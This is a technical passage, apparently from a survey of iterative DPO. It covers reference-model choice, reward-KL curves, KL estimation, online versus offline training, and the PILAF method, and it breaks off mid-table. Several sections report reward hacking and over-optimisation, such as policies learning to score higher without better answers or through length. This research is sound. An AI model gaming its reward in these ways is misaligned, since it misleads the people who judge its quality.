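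They advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO, but they offer a correction for anyone who wants to. Before each round, the trainer subtracts the implicit reward that the policy has already learned:

corrected reward = r − c × log(π_k / π₀)

If c equals β, each exact round gives π₀ × exp(r / β), just as with a fixed reference. In the example, the corrected rewards of A and B are equal after the first round, so the policy stops changing. If c is smaller than β, repeated exact rounds approach π₀ × exp(r / c) instead, and β affects only how quickly the policy gets there.

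The experimental support for their objection is weak. They tested REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.81% after three rounds and fell to 42.90% after five, while the corrected version kept improving and reached 44.07%. But the 0.9-point drop is smaller than the standard errors Lanchantin and colleagues report for the same benchmark, which are all at least 1.0 point.

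The timing doesn't match the theory either. REBEL's penalty coefficient was 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² in the other three. The compounding formula sums the inverses of these coefficients, so the last two rounds increase the total by only 0.02%. If compounding had caused the damage, nearly all of it should have come in the first round. Kim and colleagues did not run DPO itself with a moving reference.

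Labelling errors are a more practical reason for caution. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences distort one round's policy, using that policy as the next reference carries the distortion into later rounds, which can amplify it. Suppose a labeller overrates a response by 0.1 in every round, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy makes that response 1.1 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. With a moving reference, the factor is about 148 after 50 rounds of exact optimisation. Random errors that differ from round to round are less dangerous than a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because random errors partly cancel out while the true reward keeps adding up.

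Chen and colleagues studied loops in which the latest policy influences both the next responses and the next reference. They proved that such loops can fail if the updates are aggressive and the responses are mostly on-policy. The policy can collapse onto extreme solutions when preferences have a consistent and sufficiently strong order, and it can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that mostly gives B will shift towards A, then towards C, and then back to B. Their main analysis concerns IPO, but they found similar behaviour for DPO. They also identified settings that guarantee convergence, so updating the reference doesn't always lead to failure.

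### A proof that seems to disagree

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, appear to prove the opposite of what Kim and colleagues claim. They state that iterative DPO with the previous policy as its reference gets closer to the optimal policy π⋆ in every round:

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k)

They define π⋆ as proportional to exp(r), which gives A a probability of 0.731 and B 0.269 in the two-response example. The policy equals π⋆ after one round, so the divergence is zero. The second round raises the policy's probability of A to 0.881 and the divergence to 0.08. The divergence reaches 0.27 after the third round, so the inequality is false for this π⋆.

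The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that π⋆ has the highest possible expected reward. A policy proportional to exp(r) generally doesn't, since always giving the best response earns more. If we redefine π⋆ as the policy that always gives the best response, the argument works, and the divergence in the example falls from 0.69 to 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05. This result agrees with Kim and colleagues, although one paper calls the outcome convergence to the optimum and the other calls it collapse.

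Li and colleagues also prove a sound result about SPIN, a related method in which the winning response always comes from a fixed set of expert answers and the losing one from the current policy. For β of at least 1, each exact round multiplies the KL divergence from the expert distribution to the policy by at most 1 − 1/β. SPIN also uses a moving reference, but it doesn't overshoot, because once the policy matches the expert distribution, winners and losers come from the same distribution and there is nothing left to learn. In ordinary DPO, the labeller still prefers A to B after the policy has reached its target, and a moving reference makes the policy learn that preference again.

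Much of the disagreement about reference models is therefore about which policy training should aim for. Someone who wants the most correct answers can reasonably accept a policy that Kim and colleagues would reject. Different targets don't explain why five adapters rescued BPO, why Lanchantin's fixed-reference runs collapsed or why Xiong, Shi and colleagues' fixed run finished so low. Those results depend on how training behaves long before it reaches any ideal policy, which the theory of exact rounds does little to explain.

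### Making KL values comparable

If one experimenter runs the two-response example for one round with the starting model as the reference, the result is a reward of 0.73 at a KL of 0.11. If another runs it for three rounds and updates the reference after each, the result is a reward of 0.95 at a KL of 0.03 from the latest reference. The second model's KL from the starting model is 0.50, more than four times the first model's, yet it looks about a quarter as large in the reported figures.

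Adding up the divergences from each round doesn't solve the problem, since 0.11, 0.07 and 0.03 add up to only 0.21. The experimenter has to keep a frozen copy of the starting model and measure every checkpoint against it, whatever reference the loss uses. This matters even when two data-generation strategies run in the same loop, because after the first round each run has its own reference, and their KL values are no longer measured against the same model.

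A report of KL values therefore has to name the checkpoint they are measured from, give β, and state when and how many times the loss's reference changed. If it also includes J, it has to state which β and which model were used to compute it. When a method with a moving reference beats one with a fixed reference, another fixed-reference run with β divided by the number of rounds would help show whether the method is better or just less constrained.

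In the example, the policy after three rounds is only less restrained than the policy after one. It is the ideal policy for β = 1/3, so no policy has a higher reward at the same divergence from the starting model. The policy after one round also has the highest possible reward at its own, smaller divergence. With exact updates, moving the reference takes the policy further along the best possible reward-KL curve without raising the curve.

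## Why experiments compare reward against KL divergence

A strategy can end with a higher average reward without being better. Its policy may only have moved further from the starting model, which tends to happen when the reference model is also updated. The policy may also have learned to score higher without giving better answers, as happened in one of Sun and colleagues' runs. Researchers therefore often plot each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the starting model and compare the curves.

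### Gold and proxy rewards

Comparing reward against KL divergence largely goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a learned measure of quality after real quality has stopped improving. Measuring this with human judges takes a great many labels, so the paper instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth.

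The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

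If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's reward is set to zero, two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

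Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score, but the team found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that learns from M comparisons and moves K nats from its start can then expect to gain at most

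s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The K in this formula accounts for the square root in the earlier curves: doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The other limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of those can only be so good. Ten times as many comparisons make only about 2.3 more nats worth spending.

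Treating rewards as independent is crude because it implies that a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. The rule still explained 97% to 99% of the variation when a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. But Aouad and colleagues tested it on best-of-n and on reweighting the starting model's responses, not on DPO, so DPO users can't use it to determine how many nats of KL divergence are safe.

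### DPO over-optimises too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the TL;DR summaries with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, although the largest model showed little decline with IPO.

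With weak KL penalties, most runs reached their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the later decline. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates much better than a quadratic in KL did, but about as well as a quadratic in the square root of KL. The evidence that win rate rises and then falls as KL grows is therefore stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

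Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a checkpoint's win rate and either its loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward, so the usual training statistics did not reveal over-optimization. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also warn against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training. They attribute over-optimization to DPO giving a preference learned from a few examples as much weight as a well-supported one. To address this, they train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them assign high probability. This improved on ordinary DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

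Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a reason why fresh responses should help. Let ρ be the winner's log-ratio between policy and reference minus the loser's. Early in training, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the last term, which contains ρ², limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of ρ² points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term acts as a KL penalty. With old responses, it restrains the policy only on the text in the dataset, and probability can shift to responses that nobody has judged.

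In the summarisation runs with β = 0.01, offline DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Reweighting the old pairs to imitate fresh ones, with a cap on the weights, prevented the decline and held the KL divergence at about 30 nats. The argument relies on an approximation that is good only while βρ is small, so it weakens as training continues, but the experiment supports it.

Iteration can also reduce over-optimisation if the labeller improves between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to a gold model, with little further improvement after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice. Many iterative DPO experiments use the same labeller throughout, so they don't get this benefit.

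### Estimating KL from sampled responses

Nobody can average over every response a language model could give, so experimenters estimate the KL divergence from samples. They sample responses from the policy and calculate each token's probability under both models. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response:

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

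Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the tokens before it. Suppose the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9 under the reference model. The tokens' log-ratios are about 0.69, 0.69 and 0, and the answer's log-ratio is their sum, about 1.39. Averaging this sum over many prompts and sampled answers estimates the divergence in nats. The answers have to be sampled from the policy, because an average over an old dataset does not estimate this divergence.

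A single answer's sum is negative if the answer is more likely under the reference model than under the policy. A small sample can therefore produce a negative estimate, even though the true divergence is never below zero. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, avoid this by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, then adding these divergences together.

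One test of this method used a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the method reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A popular estimator that also avoids negative values did far worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. An error that large could easily reverse a comparison between two data-generation strategies.

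Longer answers raise KL because each extra token adds a term that is zero or positive on average. At a steady 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer contributes 2 nats and a 500-token answer contributes 10. A policy can therefore move right on the plot of reward against KL just by producing longer answers.

In practice the increase isn't proportional. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared Dong and colleagues' final iterative DPO model with its supervised starting model, token by token. The divergence was high in the first tokens and then dropped considerably. A plausible reason is that once an answer has begun in the new style, both models would continue it in much the same way.

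Qi and colleagues also used the DPO model to generate only the beginning of each answer and the starting model to generate the rest. This gave more reward for the same KL than blending the two models' probabilities throughout the answer. Training had therefore mostly changed how answers began, at least as measured by a reward model.

By the formula given earlier for best-of-N sampling, choosing the best of eight samples gives a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats. Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. By the same formula, the film-review model had moved as far as choosing the best of about 2,300 samples would move it, and reaching 30 nats would take tens of trillions of samples.

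Much of the KL divergence from training evidently comes from changes that the reward doesn't require. Gao and colleagues found the same for reinforcement learning and warned against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Using it to compare strategies that share the same loss and training procedure is safer, though a strategy can still affect how much KL accompanies each gain in reward.

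### Reading a reward-KL curve

Each checkpoint is a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical one. If one strategy's curve lies above another's at every divergence that both reach, the first dominates: whatever distance from the starting model is acceptable, it gives more reward. Often the curves cross instead. In this invented example, strategy A is better close to the starting model and strategy B further away:

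| KL in nats | Reward, A | Reward, B | J at β = 0.1 (A / B) | J at β = 0.2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 / 1.1 | −0.2 / 0.1 |

The regularised objective J, which is reward minus β times KL, ranks checkpoints only for a chosen β. All points with the same J lie on a straight line of slope β, and a curve's best checkpoint is the first one such a line touches as it slides down from above. At β = 0.1, B's last checkpoint has the highest J, at 1.1, but at β = 0.2 the line is steeper and A's first checkpoint is best, with 0.6. If a paper reports J for only one β, a different choice might reverse its ranking.

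Final checkpoints alone are less informative than the full curve of reward against KL divergence. If strategy A stopped at a KL of 5 nats with a reward of 1.5 and strategy B at 10 nats with 2.1, B might achieve more reward at the same KL, or it might only have moved further along the same curve. Measuring both runs throughout training would distinguish these cases and show whether an earlier checkpoint was better than the final one, as often happens with offline DPO.

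However, a plot of reward against KL divergence doesn't show how many labels or updates each strategy used. Two strategies can trace the same curve even when one needs five times as many labels or updates to get equally far. When labels are expensive, a plot of reward against the number of labels is more useful.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

The best-known use of such curves in this field is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether fresh responses help when online and offline methods learn from the same labels. Guo and colleagues' earlier comparison left this question open because its online run also used a different labeller.

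An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled four public datasets: TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, the team first trained a proxy preference model on the same labels, and the proxy judged the policy's own responses at every step. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and both policies used the IPO loss.

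The gold model judged every checkpoint against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. The team estimated KL with the token-by-token method on 256 prompts. (The formula printed in the paper has its ratio upside down, which would make the divergence negative, but the procedure in the appendix is the standard one.)

Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, by a larger margin on summaries and helpfulness. Both methods eventually over-optimised. The gap is more convincing because offline training had some advantages. It learned from the gold labels without a proxy, and the team pooled its results over many settings, while the online runs used one fixed configuration.

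Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations. The first was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test it, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chat Arena, where they came close to online training.

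This fits poorly with the coverage theory of Kim and colleagues, in which the order of the pairs makes no difference to a learner that fully minimises its loss. Real training stops well short of that, so the timing of a pair can matter. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which fell only when the team shuffled more thoroughly. That agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that somewhat outdated responses work almost as well as new ones.

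The second possible explanation was that the old datasets contained low-quality responses. To test this, the team generated new pairs from the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, because the policy being trained was still far from producing such good responses and learned little from them.

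Another possibility was that the proxy is a better judge than the offline policy's implicit reward. The proxy was more accurate, classifying 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate among offline checkpoints, and the online policies, which wrote better answers, classified fewer than 50% of the original pairs correctly.

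Changing the loss didn't remove the gap either. When the team trained the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, online training kept its lead except on Chat Arena. The shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training with this loss, so the range of responses may explain more of the gap in this case. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

In a last experiment, the team built offline datasets from the starting model and two checkpoints of the online run, taken after 800 and 4,000 steps. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from step 800 worked much better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The contrast between the two responses therefore mattered less than having at least one that the policy might have written when training began. The original pairs, which resembled the starting model's own responses, were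 also hard to improve on.

The experiments used small, older T5 models and IPO rather than DPO, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over. The shuffling test is still the best evidence in this literature that it matters when a policy sees a response, not just which responses it sees.

### When the labeller is also the judge

The decline in the online runs was visible because a proxy model labelled the data and the gold model scored the policies. If the labeller also scores the finished policies, the experimenter sees only the proxy score, which in Gao and colleagues' runs kept rising long after the gold score had peaked.

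When the same gold model labels the training data and scores the policies, a plot of reward against KL divergence can still show some kinds of over-optimisation. Tang and colleagues trained offline policies on the gold model's labels, and the policies still got worse as measured by that model. This can happen because a finite set of labels is an imperfect stand-in for the labeller, and a policy can over-optimise against those labels. But the plot can't show a policy exploiting the labeller's own faults, because the judge has the same faults. Online training is the most exposed to this problem, since it keeps using the labeller to label new responses.

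Some experiments deliberately use a reward model in place of humans, both to label preferences and to evaluate the resulting policy. They can fairly measure how quickly the policy learns that model's preferences under each strategy, which is the main purpose of comparing strategies. They don't measure whether people would prefer the resulting policy.

The ranking of two policies can change with the judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared DPO with a length-penalised version on Anthropic's conversations. The length-penalised version had a higher win rate than DPO under a reward model (83.9% against 81.8%) but a much lower one under GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%). GPT-4 may have favoured long answers, so the disagreement doesn't show which judge was right. Still, a two-point lead under one reward model is weak evidence of a better policy.

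### Arbitrary scales and longer answers

Reward scores also have no natural zero or unit. If the labeller always picks the response with the higher score, doubling every score changes no labels. But it doubles every reward gap on the plot, and β must also double for J to rank the checkpoints the same way. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. Without a step like this, a gain of 0.3 on one reward model can't be compared with a gain of 0.3 on another.

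Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, report average rewards of −6.57, −5.28 and −4.31 for the responses in three successive rounds. The negative signs have no significance, but the increase means that the labeller scored later responses higher on average. A labeller may score responses higher partly because they are longer, and their experiment shows how much difference this can make.

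They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. After three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, the model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's, with repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. To prevent this, they added a length term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of winner − log-ratio of loser) + α × (length of winner − length of loser))

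With α set to 0.02 and length measured in tokens, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser adds 2 inside σ, as though the policy had already learned part of the preference. When the two log-ratios are equal, this lowers the pair's weight in the update from 0.5 to 0.12. A winner that is 100 tokens shorter gets a weight of 0.88. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the winner's length doesn't account for the preference. The team left the length term out of the first round, when answers were still short.

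| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length term | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Ordinary iterative DPO has the best raw win rate by 7 points, but after adjusting for length it is 5 points behind the version with the length term. Liu and colleagues stress that their method beats ordinary iterative DPO on every benchmark except the raw win rate, but on Arena-Hard a single round of offline DPO beat both. Accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 72.0% for the starting model to 65.8% with the length term, which a plot of the labeller's rewards would not have shown.

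Controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation in general. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate with a length penalty as without one. They also found that length predicted the implicit reward best in the smallest models and in runs that stayed close to the starting model. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the labels first. If so, policies at the low-KL end of a reward-KL curve, which looks the safest, may have learned a good deal of verbosity.

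### What a small divergence allows

KL is an average, and a rare but serious change adds little to it. Suppose the starting model gives some harmful response once in a million answers and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, with everything else in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The response has become 10,000 times as common, with a fifteenth of the KL divergence of best-of-8 sampling. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at low KL, and that a large divergence may come from changes unrelated to the reward.

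Keeping a model close to its starting point in one phase of training may not prevent reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training with a high β made reward hacking worse when reasoning models later trained online.

Lambert notes that researchers watch for very high KL divergence because it can indicate a bug or a broken model, but a large divergence doesn't prove failure. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that performed well far from its starting model. The policy's reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, and training against it needed no KL penalty. How far a policy can safely move depends on how reliable its labeller is, but KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved.

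## PILAF: a rule for generating pairs from two models

If J is the goal, the best pairs are those whose DPO updates raise J fastest. Feng and colleagues point out that when the policy generates both responses, the DPO update can go in a different direction from the one that raises J fastest. They propose policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback (PILAF), which generates about half of its pairs from two slightly altered versions of the policy. They posted the paper in February 2025 and published it at ICML that July.

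### Why ordinary pairs can pull the wrong way

Take two responses, a and b, to the same prompt, and define three quantities:

- t is the true reward of a minus the true reward of b
- m is the same difference in the policy's implicit rewards
- g is the gradient of m, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters increases m fastest

If the policy draws both responses independently, the direction in which J rises fastest is

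∇J = (1 / 2β) × average of (t − m) × g

and the direction in which DPO moves the policy, with L as the average loss, is

−∇L = average of (σ(t) − σ(m)) × g

Both formulas push m towards t. But the first measures the error in units of reward, and the second measures it as an error in the predicted probability that a wins. Here are two pairs with the same error in reward:

| True gap t | Implicit gap m | Error in reward | Error in probability |
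|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.029 |

These pairs contribute equally to the gradient of J, but the second has only an eighth of the first one's weight in the DPO update. In the second pair, the policy already gives one response a 95% chance of winning, close to the correct 98%, so fixing the error hardly changes the loss.

If a prompt had only two possible responses, weighting pairs wrongly would affect only the size of the update. With more responses, different pairs move the parameters in different directions, so wrong weights also change the overall direction. The problem is small at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and every m is zero, and grows as the implicit rewards spread out.

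### Turning probabilities back into rewards

For small errors, the difference between the two sigmoids is roughly the slope of the sigmoid times the difference in rewards:

σ(t) − σ(m) ≈ σ′(m) × (t − m), where σ′(m) = 1 / (2 + e^m + e^(−m))

The slope is 0.25 when the implicit gap m is 0 and 0.045 when m is 3. It is the only unwanted factor in the DPO update, so the generator can cancel it by multiplying each pair's frequency by a factor proportional to 2 + e^m + e^(−m). This factor is 5.5 times as large for a pair with a gap of 3 as for a pair with no gap.

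To achieve this, Feng and colleagues define two tilted policies, where r̂ is the implicit reward:

π₊(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z₊(x)

π₋(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(−r̂(x, y)) / Z₋(x)

π₊ favours responses that the policy rates highly, and π₋ favours those it rates poorly. Z₊ and Z₋ make each model's probabilities add up to one. If a comes from π₊ and b from π₋, the pair's probability is its ordinary probability times e^m, divided by Z₊Z₋. If a comes from π₋ and b from π₊, e^(−m) replaces e^m. The generator needs these two exponential terms and a third term, the constant 2, which ordinary pairs supply.

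The theoretical version of the method, T-PILAF, combines them as follows:

1. With probability Z₊Z₋ / (1 + Z₊Z₋), draw one response from π₊ and the other from π₋.
2. Otherwise, draw both from the policy.
3. Multiply the loss for the prompt by w(x) = (1 + Z₊Z₋) / Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z₊Z₋ over all prompts.

The weight in the last step is necessary because Z₊ and Z₋ vary between prompts. With all three steps in place, the slopes cancel and the gradients line up:

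∇L = −(β / Z̄) × ∇J + T₂

T₂ is the error from treating the sigmoid as a straight line. In the example above, dividing each error in probability by the slope gives 0.92 and 0.65. Their ratio is 1.4 instead of 7.9, but it should be 1. If both errors in reward were 0.1 instead of 1, the same division would give 0.0999 and 0.0956, both close to the true error.

Feng and colleagues prove that if all true and implicit rewards lie between −R and R, the length of T₂ is at most

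0.1 × (1 + e^(2R)) × (G / Z̄) × average of (t − m)²

where G is the greatest length of the implicit reward's gradient. The factor 0.1 × (1 + e^(2R)) is 0.8 for R = 1 but about 2,200 for R = 5. So the theorem guarantees good alignment only once the policy's implicit rewards are nearly right, when there is least left to learn.

The gradient argument alone doesn't require a new way of generating responses. A trainer could draw ordinary pairs and multiply each update by 2 + e^m + e^(−m), and the average update would be the same. The updates would be noisier, though, because a single label on a lopsided pair would count 5.5 times or more, whereas T-PILAF collects extra labels for such pairs. Feng and colleagues didn't test this alternative. Testing it would have shown how much of PILAF's benefit comes from the responses themselves.

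The correction is also unnecessary if the labeller supplies scores. REBEL, the reward-matching method that Kim and colleagues tested, minimises a squared error that contains t − m directly. With ordinary pairs from the current policy and a fixed reference model, the gradient of that error already points along the gradient of J. PILAF is therefore most useful when the labeller can only say which response is better, as is usual with human labellers.

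### Which comparisons teach the most

The second part of the theory is about noise in the labels. Feng and colleagues show that, for any data-generation strategy, the information in a labelled pair is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × g gᵀ

where p is the probability that the labeller prefers a, and the matrix g gᵀ records which combinations of parameters the comparison can help to estimate. The first part, p(1 − p), is largest when the true rewards are equal. It is 0.25 then, and 0.045 when they differ by 3, because the labeller's choice is almost a foregone conclusion. The second part is large when the two responses have very different gradients. The most informative pairs are therefore about equally good but differ in ways that matter to the model.

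Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) reach a similar view in *Active Reward Modeling*. They recommend choosing pairs for labelling by balancing moderate differences in reward against wide exploration of the model's internal representations of responses.

T-PILAF produces more pairs with a large implicit gap, whose labels are the least informative. When the implicit rewards are correct, p(1 − p) equals the slope σ′(m), so the extra pairs exactly make up for the lower information in each. Training then estimates each combination of parameters with a precision proportional to how sharply J falls when that combination is wrong. From this, Feng and colleagues derive that the policy's shortfall from the best possible J is at most of the order d / n, for d parameters and n pairs.

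They describe the method as optimal, but the theorem only limits T-PILAF's own shortfall. It doesn't show that other strategies do worse, and their formula for general strategies can be used to check. Suppose that responses have several features, each of which is present half the time, independently of the others. One feature raises the reward by 3 and the others have no effect, but the learner has to discover this from the labels. When the policy is already close to ideal, the variances of the estimated effects are:

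| Feature | Ordinary pairs | T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the reward by 3 | 44 / n | 26 / n |
| Has no effect | 14 / n | 26 / n |

T-PILAF learns the important feature faster and the irrelevant ones more slowly. An error about either kind lowers J by the same amount, because wrongly favouring an irrelevant feature also moves the policy away from the reference model without improving its answers. T-PILAF has lower total variance than ordinary pairs when there is one irrelevant feature (52 against 58), but higher when there are two (78 against 71). Real answers differ in many ways that hardly affect their quality, so T-PILAF's statistical advantage is far from certain.

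### The rule for real language models

Computing Z₊ and Z₋ is infeasible for a language model, as is computing the Z in the derivation of DPO. Feng and colleagues therefore set both to 1 in PILAF, the practical version. This makes the probability of using the tilted policies one half, makes the weights equal, and lets the trainer use the ordinary DPO loss.

The tilted policies themselves also need an approximation. A language model first gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. PILAF combines the logits of the policy, h, with those of the reference model, h_ref:

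π₊: softmax((1 + β) × h − β × h_ref)

π₋: softmax((1 − β) × h + β × h_ref)

For each prompt, with probability one half, PILAF draws both responses from the policy. Otherwise it draws one response from π₊ and the other from π₋, which requires running both models for every token. The labeller sees two responses in either case.

Suppose the next token has two options, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The policy's logits differ by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 and the reference model's by zero. For π₊ the difference becomes 1.1 × 1.386 = 1.525, which gives the first token a probability of 0.821. For π₋ it becomes 0.9 × 1.386 = 1.248, which gives 0.777.

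The rule for mixing logits comes from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which used it to adjust the strength of the KL penalty after training. Liu and colleagues showed that adding λ times the policy's logits to 1 − λ times the reference model's approximates a policy trained with β / λ in place of β. PILAF uses λ = 1 + β for one response and λ = 1 − β for the other. At β = 0.1, the first response comes from roughly the policy that training with β = 0.091 would produce, and the second from the policy for β = 0.111. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ up to 10, where answers began to lose coherence, but PILAF's values at this β are 1.1 and 0.9.

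The rule adds no settings to tune. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference is the logarithm of the labeller's odds, so rewards have a natural unit and the coefficient of r̂ in exp(r̂) is fixed at 1. The size of the change to the logits depends only on β. The probabilities in the example would be 0.802 and 0.798 at β = 0.01, and π₋ would be the reference model at β = 1.

PILAF produces something other than ordinary pairs only when the policy has moved away from the reference model. If the loop replaces the reference model with the policy at every update, as BPO does, the two sets of logits are identical and PILAF produces only ordinary pairs. The same is true in the first round of iterative DPO, where the generator is the reference model.

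### How small shifts add up

The small change from 0.8 to 0.821 applies at every token, so its effect accumulates over a response. Suppose a response consists of 200 tokens, each with the probabilities in the example. On average, a response from π₊ contains the first option 164 times and one from π₋ contains it 155 times. Each token that switches to the first option raises the log-ratio by 1.386, so the average implicit rewards of the two responses differ by 1.23.

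The gap between two ordinary responses averages zero, but random variation gives it a standard deviation of 1.11, which is about the size of the tilt. The tilted gap grows in proportion to length, while the random variation grows with the square root of length, so at 500 tokens the tilted gap is 3.1 and the random variation is only 1.75.

Each tilted policy still stays close to the original. In the 200-token example, each has a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats from the original policy, while choosing the best of eight samples can produce a divergence of up to 1.2 nats.

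### What setting the normalisers to 1 changes

Feng and colleagues justify setting Z₊ and Z₋ to 1 by arguing that exp(r̂) is close to 1 when β is small, but exp(r̂) isn't close to 1 late in training. The average implicit reward is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which was 25 nats for the final PILAF policy in their iterative experiment. With β = 0.1, the average implicit reward is 2.5, so Z₊ is at least e^2.5, or about 12, for a typical prompt.

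The scheme depends only on the product Z₊Z₋, so much of the error cancels. In the 200-token example, Z₊ is 64 and Z₋ is 0.03, but their product is 1.85. T-PILAF would use the tilted policies for 65% of pairs, which isn't very different from PILAF's 50%.

The product depends on how much the implicit reward varies among the policy's responses to one prompt. If that variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the product is exp(s²):

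| s | Z₊Z₋ | Pairs from the tilted policies under T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|
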